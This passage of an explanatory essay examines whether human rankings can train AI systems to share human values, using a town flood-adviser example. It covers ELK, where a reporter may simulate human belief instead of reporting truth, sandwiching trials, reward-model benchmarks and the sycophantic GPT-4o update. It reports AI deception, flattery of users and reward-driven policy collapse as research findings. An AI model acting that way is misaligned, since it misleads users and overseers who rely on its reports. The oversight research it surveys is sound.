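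| Comparisons | If q never varied | If q varied but she couldn't perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 99 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 9,999 | 6 | 0.06 |

If she would strongly dislike q once she understood it, with w3 = −2, the timetable is worth 6 less than the adviser predicts. After 9,999 comparisons, the adviser reports an uncertainty of 0.06, a hundredth of that error. Pessimistic scoring would hardly help, because it would subtract only 0.06.

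Active query selection can turn the flat case into this one. An adviser that is very uncertain about w3 will ask about pairs that differ in q, because it expects to learn a lot from them. It will then infer from the council member's guesses that q doesn't matter.

### Values defined within a world model

So far, w3 has been a number waiting for the adviser to find it. Wentworth's argument implies that there may be no such number. When the council member evaluates an action, she in effect calculates:

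expected utility = sum over situations of (chance she gives the situation if the adviser acts × her utility for it)

Both factors refer to situations as her own world model describes them, mostly in terms of *latent variables*, which are things she infers rather than observes directly. For example, she infers from the light reaching her eyes that there are trees and neighbours, and whether the neighbours are happy. Her utility depends on how these things really are. She wants her neighbours to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may care about people she will never meet.

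But some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. The AI can't use the person's world model, because that model makes bad predictions. If the AI uses its own model, the thing the person values may not appear in it. With q the mismatch is reversed, because the adviser's model contains something that is not an input to her utility function.

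Wentworth concludes that learning from ranked actions would work for ideal reasoners who had unlimited computing power and accurate world models that could represent everything the AI might do. Some concepts, such as "tree", should be easy to match. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien intelligence could find the pattern useful.

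One proposal is therefore to find people's concepts inside the AI's model and translate between the two. The AI would predict the future in its own terms and then calculate:

value of a future = average of her utility over the descriptions, in her terms, that best match it

This would let the adviser combine its better forecasts with her values. It could work well for a dry lane, but the best description of the timetable in her terms leaves out q, so the adviser would value the plan as if q were absent. The translation also has to work for the very unusual plans that a search for high values tends to find. Sceptics add that much human knowledge isn't a summary of physical facts at any level of detail, so there may be nothing simple for the translation to match.

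The adviser could avoid translation by searching for plans that look good in her own world model. It would then also inherit her wrong predictions.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Even with familiar concepts, it is hard to train an AI to report what its model contains. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. In the standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

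The developers want a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. When the camera footage is accurate, the two give the same answers and get the same reward. Their answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, but people can't detect this case, so they can't supply the right answer for it.

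According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for solutions received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. A proposal could win if it handled the counterexamples already known. The organisers then described the main families of proposals and gave counterexamples to them.

In one prize-winning proposal, a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing the diamond in place. Over ten attempts the screen goes up faster and faster, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then switches to "there". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state barely changes. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would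 then barely change its state but reverse the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change sharply.

Such counterexamples show that a proposal could fail, without showing that it usually would. For one family of proposals, the Alignment Research Center expects a real system to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

Even a perfect direct translator would truthfully answer only the questions it was asked. The council member could ask about the lane, the cost or the families, but she wouldn't think to ask about q. She could ask whether she would object to the plan if she understood it, but the answer depends on her values, and one aim of ELK was to avoid having to learn those.

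In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Miles argues that this separation fails even for existing concepts. Training on factual questions may teach an AI how people use a concept today, but people revise the concept when they meet a sufficiently new case, and how they revise it depends on what they care about.

For example, the adviser might learn the word "flooded" from thousands of ordinary houses, then propose houses that float up with the river. Residents could disagree about whether a floating house is flooded when there are two metres of water under it. A resident who cares about ruined carpets would say no, but one who cares about walking to the shops might say yes. Both would have agreed about every ordinary house, so the factual questions could not have shown whether either would call a floating house flooded.

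A reply to Wentworth's essay points out that people constantly revise their concepts, and sometimes find that a thing they valued doesn't exist. This makes the problem harder, but the AI could learn how people think such revisions ought to go and follow that. The rankings would then have to cover ways of changing one's mind, which are probably harder to judge than flood measures.

### Teaching machine concepts to chess champions

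If the council member could learn what q is, she could rank the timetable properly. The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

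The team represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play and prefers some to others. If a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. The team therefore looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied this condition at each step t:

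v · z(preferred line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t)

Here z is the network's activity at that step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Like fitting a reward model, this procedure starts from preferences between options, but here the preferences are the machine's own and the result is a concept.

The team then kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether the network then played unseen positions more like AlphaZero. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), a member of the team, reports that they filtered out 96% of the concepts. To select for novelty, they kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could.

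The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, saw what AlphaZero would have played in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the share of puzzles in which each player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
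| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the overall rise, but the fourth player would have improved by only one puzzle.

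In one position Kim describes, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players conventionally value at 9, for pieces worth 6. Human players usually do this only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it for long-term control of the board. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas clever but unnatural and hard to spot, and there were some concepts that none of them learned.

This is encouraging, since Kim says coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing. But the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and in chess its record of winning gives good reason to think agreement is an improvement. The town has no such record for the timetable. If the council member starts to rank the timetable first after a few lessons from the adviser, she may have understood q, or she may just have learned to agree. The study also chose its concepts for being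 teachable, and its students were among the best players in the world.

### Does it help to share human concepts?

A designer could instead give the AI a more human way of representing the world. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this makes values easier to learn.

They describe a representation by how similar it makes any two actions. An AI that has learned the values of some actions can predict the value of a new one from its similarity to them. With two known actions, y1 and y2, that are equally similar to the new one, their formula is:

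prediction = s × (y1 + y2) / (1 + k)

Here s is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and k is the similarity between the known ones. Suppose the known values are 6 and 8, and a person would put s at 0.6 and k at 0.5. The prediction is then 5.6. If the AI puts s at 0.3, the prediction falls to 2.8. If it keeps s at 0.6 but puts k at 0.2, the prediction rises to 7.0, an error half as large. Misjudging how a new action resembles the known ones causes a larger error than misjudging how the known ones resemble each other.

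The team then collected people's judgments of 50 short action descriptions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They built learning agents that used similarities taken from 20 language models of various kinds. Each agent chose among 25 of the actions and received scores based on human ratings, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Agents with more human-like similarities chose better actions in both phases and made fewer immoral choices while learning.

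The pattern held for nine of ten values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies from person to person. When Wynn and colleagues instead rewarded agents based on the number of characters in a description, human-like similarities were not the best choice, so their benefit is specific to human values.

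The agents learned from numerical scores, not rankings, and people already understood every action. For the timetable, a fully human-like representation would have the same gap as the council member's. The adviser would group the plan with other cheap, harmless measures and predict that she would like it. It would predict her ranking very well, but no one could discover q from its representation.

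### How large the gap is

AlphaZero trained without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so there is much stronger reason to expect them to share human concepts. A model with nothing like the concept of fairness would be bad at predicting how people argue. This supports the view that the problem is smaller than it sounds, at least for today's chatbots.

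But an AI can have every human concept and others as well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

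Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider the argument that larger models will close the gap on their own. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human ability, but expect it to widen once machines surpass people, because no one yet knows how to do things beyond human ability.

That conclusion doesn't follow for every superhuman skill. Schut and colleagues note that a machine may also win through greater computing power or through new reasoning with existing knowledge. Even the concepts they taught often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual rules. If a drainage plan works because the adviser checked ten million combinations of ordinary pipes, judging it takes a lot of work, but someone could still explain any part of it. Actions that fit no human concept are more likely when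 an AI learns from outcomes, as AlphaZero did, because nothing keeps its concepts close to human ones.

### Responses to a plan nobody can explain

The simplest response is to describe the timetable by consequences that the council member recognises. The medieval farmer didn't need to understand genes to prefer wheat that survives blight. Such a description is enough if everything the council member would care about in q eventually appears in terms she knows. But the adviser has to choose which consequences to mention, and it may not know which ones matter to her. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a distant country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important, the pictures may not show it, and the person would then rank the worlds about equally.

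Another response is to give q a name and teach people what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a language model new words. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produced the kind of answer they wanted. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the explanation, they used it in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

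Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers or flattery, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer explanations closed 83%, and its first one-word synonym closed 25%. For a new word that made the model use "like" more often, the word closed 103% of the gap and the explanation closed 32%.

Some of the synonyms would have misled a person. For example, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant answering in one sentence. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the model's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another model's replies also became much shorter. The check tests whether an explanation works on a model, so an explanation of q could pass without helping the council member understand q. The researchers also already knew the seven concepts, so this is a weak test of whether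 a model can explain an unfamiliar one.

If the council member could answer "I cannot tell" instead of guessing, the uncertainty about the timetable in the example above would stay at 6 rather than shrink to 0.06. But she would give that answer only if she noticed that she was missing something. The timetable looks cheap and harmless, so she would probably rank it without hesitation, as the farmer would have ranked the wheat.

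Finally, the town could bar any plan that the adviser can't explain. Christiano illustrates the resulting dilemma with an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

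With the earlier numbers from the town's version, the timetable is worth 3 more than the levee on cost and families, plus an unknown contribution from q that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 6.

| Policy | Average gain over the levee | Chance of ending up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Bar the timetable | 0 | 0% |
| Approve it without understanding q | 3.0 | 31% |
| Learn what q is worth, then decide | 4.2 | 0% |

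Learning about q gives the highest average because the town can drop the timetable whenever q turns out to be bad enough. This is worth up to 1.2 if the lessons are honest and the council member learns from them. If nobody can teach q, the choice between barring and approving depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, because a small chance of disaster can outweigh a likely gain, as with Christiano's bridge.

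A ban therefore makes most sense for actions that the town can't undo. For a reversible plan, the council could try the timetable on one tributary and stop if anything bad happened. The trial would reveal only harms that people can recognise and that appear before it ends.

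## Testing whether the rankings can be relied on

Suppose the adviser has collected several thousand comparisons from the council and residents, and the town clerk has to decide whether to train a reward model on them. She can check whether there are enough comparisons, whether people give the same answers when asked again, whether those answers are right, and how a system trained on them behaves. The first two checks take little effort, but an evaluator who is consistently wrong will pass both.

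### Are there enough answers?

Suppose 52% of residents prefer a new drainage plan to the old one, and the clerk wants to distinguish this from an even split. The number of comparisons she needs is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²)

The margin is the distance from 50%, here 0.02. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when opinion is evenly split, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of this size. The test therefore needs (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.02²) = 4,900 comparisons, and halving the margin would quadruple that number.

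| Share who prefer the new plan | Comparisons needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 163 hours |
| 55% | 784 | 26 hours |
| 60% | 196 | 6.5 hours |
| 73% | 37 | 1.2 hours |

If she collected only 500 comparisons, she would have about a one in seven chance of detecting the 52% preference, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the plans are equally good.

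These figures are for one question about two options. A reward model combines answers about many pairs, so it doesn't need thousands of answers about each pair. To find out whether more data would help, the clerk can train the model once on half the answers and once on all of them, then compare the two versions' accuracy on answers she kept out of both runs. If the version trained on all the answers is more accurate, more data will probably help.

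The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If each resident gives 50 answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.02, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The clerk then needs about 9,700 answers from 194 people. If all the answers came from one council member, the clerk could estimate her preference very precisely but still wouldn't know what the town prefers.

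*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to votes from Chatbot Arena. In six of the 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, voters' preference was within 10 percentage points of an even split. A typical pair in that group would need about 506 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Near-ties were more common in a dataset of computer code, where they made up 41% of comparisons.

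In half of the 34 Arena pairs, people preferred the winner at least 82% of the time, a margin that 26 votes would be enough to detect. These figures don't support Lee's description of small margins as the usual case. Lee's warning matters most for a developer comparing two versions of the same model.

Lee proves that choosing prompts more cleverly can't greatly reduce the number needed when a small advantage is spread evenly over all kinds of prompts. It helps only if a few kinds show most of the difference. Using a fixed set of prompts may also make preferences less variable. For the same pairs of chatbots, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed prompts, but the typical margin in MT-Bench was no larger.

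Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before paying for a full study. A pilot of that size can rule out a large difference but is too small to measure a slight one. If 56% of people prefer the new plan in a pilot of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

A simple way to test whether rankings are stable is to ask people the same question again a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people read pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions and compared the two answers in each pair. One answer drew on stored details about the person, and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

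If a person picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, her choices on two occasions will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The last column of the table gives the value of p calculated from this formula.

| First answer | Preferred the same answer again | Implied chance of the usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Strong preference | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
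| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The 80% is a rough ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Even a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would match a new answer only about 80% of the time. The ceiling is lower if some pairs are easier than others, or if people remember what they said before.

Because the sample is small, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on strong preferences. This gives cleaner answers, but leaving out the close decisions will make the model look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use.

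Asking people to rank the same actions again can reveal inconsistent answers, but not a mistake they make every time. A council member who wrongly believes the levee will keep Mill Lane dry will choose the levee again next week.

### Cycles and the order of presentation

The clerk can also look for cycles, such as a preference for the levee over the warning system, the warning system over the channel, and the channel over the levee, which no set of utilities can represent. A full ranking cannot contain a cycle, so she has to ask about each pair separately, preferably mixed in with other questions.

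One cycle doesn't prove much, because wavering produces some cycles by chance. If the three utilities are 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts a cycle in about 13% of cases, compared with 25% if she guesses every time. The rule also predicts that both directions of the cycle are equally common, whatever the utilities. If most of the cycles run the same way, one utility per option cannot explain her choices.

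The council member who could not compare a levee with a wetland would fail this test. She prefers the cheaper levee to the more expensive one 95% of the time, and she picks at random when either is paired with the wetland. She would therefore choose the cheaper levee over the more expensive one, the more expensive one over the wetland, and the wetland over the cheaper levee about 24% of the time (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5). The opposite cycle would appear only about 1% of the time. A lopsided result like this is a good reason to add an "I cannot compare these" button, though it could also mean that she judges different pairs by different standards, such as safety for one and price for another.

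The clerk can test whether presentation order affects choices by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose residents choose the levee 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, estimates the utility gap between the two measures. Half their difference, 0.49, is the bonus for coming first. With that bonus, residents choosing between two identical plans would pick the first 62% of the time.

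About 80 answers in each order would usually reveal an effect this large. Randomising the order stops the effect from consistently favouring one measure, although it still adds noise. If the adviser always lists its own favourite first, the reward model will learn the bonus for being listed first as part of the favourite's utility. AI judges need the same check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed its language-model judges each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

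### Scoring assisted evaluators against experts

So far the clerk has compared people's answers only with other answers of the same kind. To find out whether the answers are right, she needs an independent standard. One method is *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts work with the AI without help from the experts, who score the results at the end. If a method of assistance works here, developers have some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can check.

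*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
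|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants did better than they had alone and better than the AI, but the trial was easier than the full method. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers also left out one of the five participants in each group, who had scored far above the others without help. When the remaining four participants' combined confidence was at its maximum, 19% of their exam answers and 12% of their reading answers were still wrong.

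Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam result in *Confirmation bias* and found that assisted participants did worse on questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI. They therefore suggest that some of the improvement may have come from participants answering familiar questions themselves and copying the AI on the rest.

A rough calculation suggests that copying the AI's answers could account for the whole improvement on the exam questions. Each question had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone could have known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they copied the AI on the remaining 57%, and it was right 57.2% of the time, as it was when asked directly, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. This is almost exactly what they scored with its help. The same calculation for the reading task gives 72%, below the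 actual 76.8%. Those participants could ask the AI for quotations and look them up in the story, which probably helped them catch some of its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own trial with 192 people. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually right, and its initial answers were correct 75% of the time. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time. Reading arguments for both answers helped them when the AI was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their overall score.

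The clerk can run a similar test by having assisted council members and drainage engineers rank the same sample of plans, then comparing their rankings. She should also check how well the AI's ranking matches the engineers'. If it matches better than the council members' rankings do, the council members' judgment is adding errors on these plans. She still shouldn't conclude that the town can copy the AI, because an AI with a reason to mislead people may behave differently on plans that the engineers can't check.

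Newer work is starting to study tasks that have no answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies non-expert users who may lack the software expertise to specify exactly what they want or to check the result. Experts judge how closely the AI's output matches the user's intention. This is more like the town's problem than an exam, but the experts have to know what the user intended.

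Sandwiching also cannot find mistakes that the experts share. Neither the council member nor the engineers have a concept for q, the unfamiliar quantity behind the sluice-gate timetable. Their rankings could agree perfectly even if all of them would reject the timetable once they understood q.

### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

After training a reward model, the clerk can measure its *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons not used in training for which it scores the evaluator's preferred option higher. She should hold out all the answers from some people, to test whether the model works for residents whose answers it wasn't trained on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this, and its model reached 72.8% on strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an untrained language-model judge. Given the rough ceiling of 85% for strong preferences, the trained model did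 fairly well.

Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the evaluators were right. If most residents overrate the levee, the held-out answers will contain the same mistake, and the model will score well by repeating it. Developers therefore also use benchmarks with known correct answers, and test whether scores on them predict how the trained policy behaves.

Early results were encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted how much people liked the language model tuned with it. A reward model's weaker results were often more informative than its average, since training can exploit a weakness in any one subject. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether reward models could put substance ahead of style. Reward models that did well on its hard examples tended to produce policies less biased towards long or heavily formatted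 answers.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better for some uses than for others. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, on subjects such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. They also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

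The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, and those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models produced worse policies, mainly because they started from a different version of the language model than the policy did. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to predict because it changes what the policy writes, whereas best-of-n only selects from answers the policy already writes. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but doesn't guarantee it.

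Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this failure in *R-Align*. They compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The team used each model to train a copy of the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy improved, but the other's performance collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions.

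The team traced the collapse to correct choices made for bad reasons. For example, when someone says that a presentation went terribly, a reward model may choose the more sympathetic of two replies because that reply has bullet points. The choice counts as correct on the benchmark, but a policy trained on the model's judgments will learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of the worse model's correct choices had explanations that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for the other model.

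Across the reward models tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the resulting policy. When a choice counted as accurate only if the reason for it was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures come from only about seven reward models, and their accuracies on one benchmark were so close together (73% to 76%) that a weak correlation was likely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the explanations matched them. But the collapsed policy still shows that training with an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy. The clerk should therefore train a small policy and have people examine its output before she approves a larger one.

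### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A model can pass many of its developer's tests and still be bad. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

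The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

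Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the new model's behaviour on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

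The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on people's immediate reactions. If people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, thumbs-up data will teach it to agree, and the change will look like an improvement in a trial that measures thumbs-up. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without fixing this problem. The company needed a different kind of test, such as whether the model would tell users they were wrong, or how users felt about its advice a month later.

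The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that a single default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

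### Matching symptoms to causes

If the rankings fail one of these checks, the clerk can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time and asking again.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same pair change without a pattern | Random error | More answers |
| The ranking depends on which option comes first | Presentation order | Random order |
| Most cycles run in the same direction | Options that she cannot compare, or changing standards | A "cannot compare" button, or a stated standard |
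| The ranking changes when she has more time or reliable help | Lack of thought | More time or help |
| The ranking is stable but reverses after she sees what happened | False belief | Showing outcomes |
| The ranking reverses only after she learns a new idea | Missing concept | Teaching the concept, if anyone can |

Collecting more rankings reduces random error, giving people more time or help reduces mistakes from lack of thought, and showing them outcomes reduces the effect of false beliefs. These measures may not correct errors that arise because people lack a relevant concept.

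The clerk needs a control group, because people change their minds anyway. In the three-day study, 32% of preferences changed when people were asked again. Suppose 45% of the council's choices change after members get an extra hour and an AI critic. To be fairly sure that the extra time and help caused some of those changes, she would need about 216 repeated comparisons made with the extra time and help, and another 216 made without.

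Even a real change in ranking can have more than one explanation. If a critic points out that the levee's foundations are weak, the council member may reverse her ranking because she had no time to read that page, or because she had believed the foundations were sound. The critic may also have persuaded her of something false, as the trained models did to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Her confidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who did online research became more confident in the AI's answers even when the answers were wrong. Simulated outcomes can also mislead her, since hindsight feedback based on a mistaken world model can reverse a correct ranking.

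A missing concept can look like random error. When two plans differ only in q, the council member will guess between them, and the guesses will vary without a pattern. Collecting more answers, the remedy listed in the table, would only increase the reward model's false certainty about q.

A ranking that never changes is also hard to interpret. The resident who wants families to keep their homes will rightly still put the levee first after more questions, an extra afternoon of study and a simulated flood. Someone who lacks an important concept may give the same answers. The clerk can tell them apart only if somebody identifies the missing concept and explains it to both.
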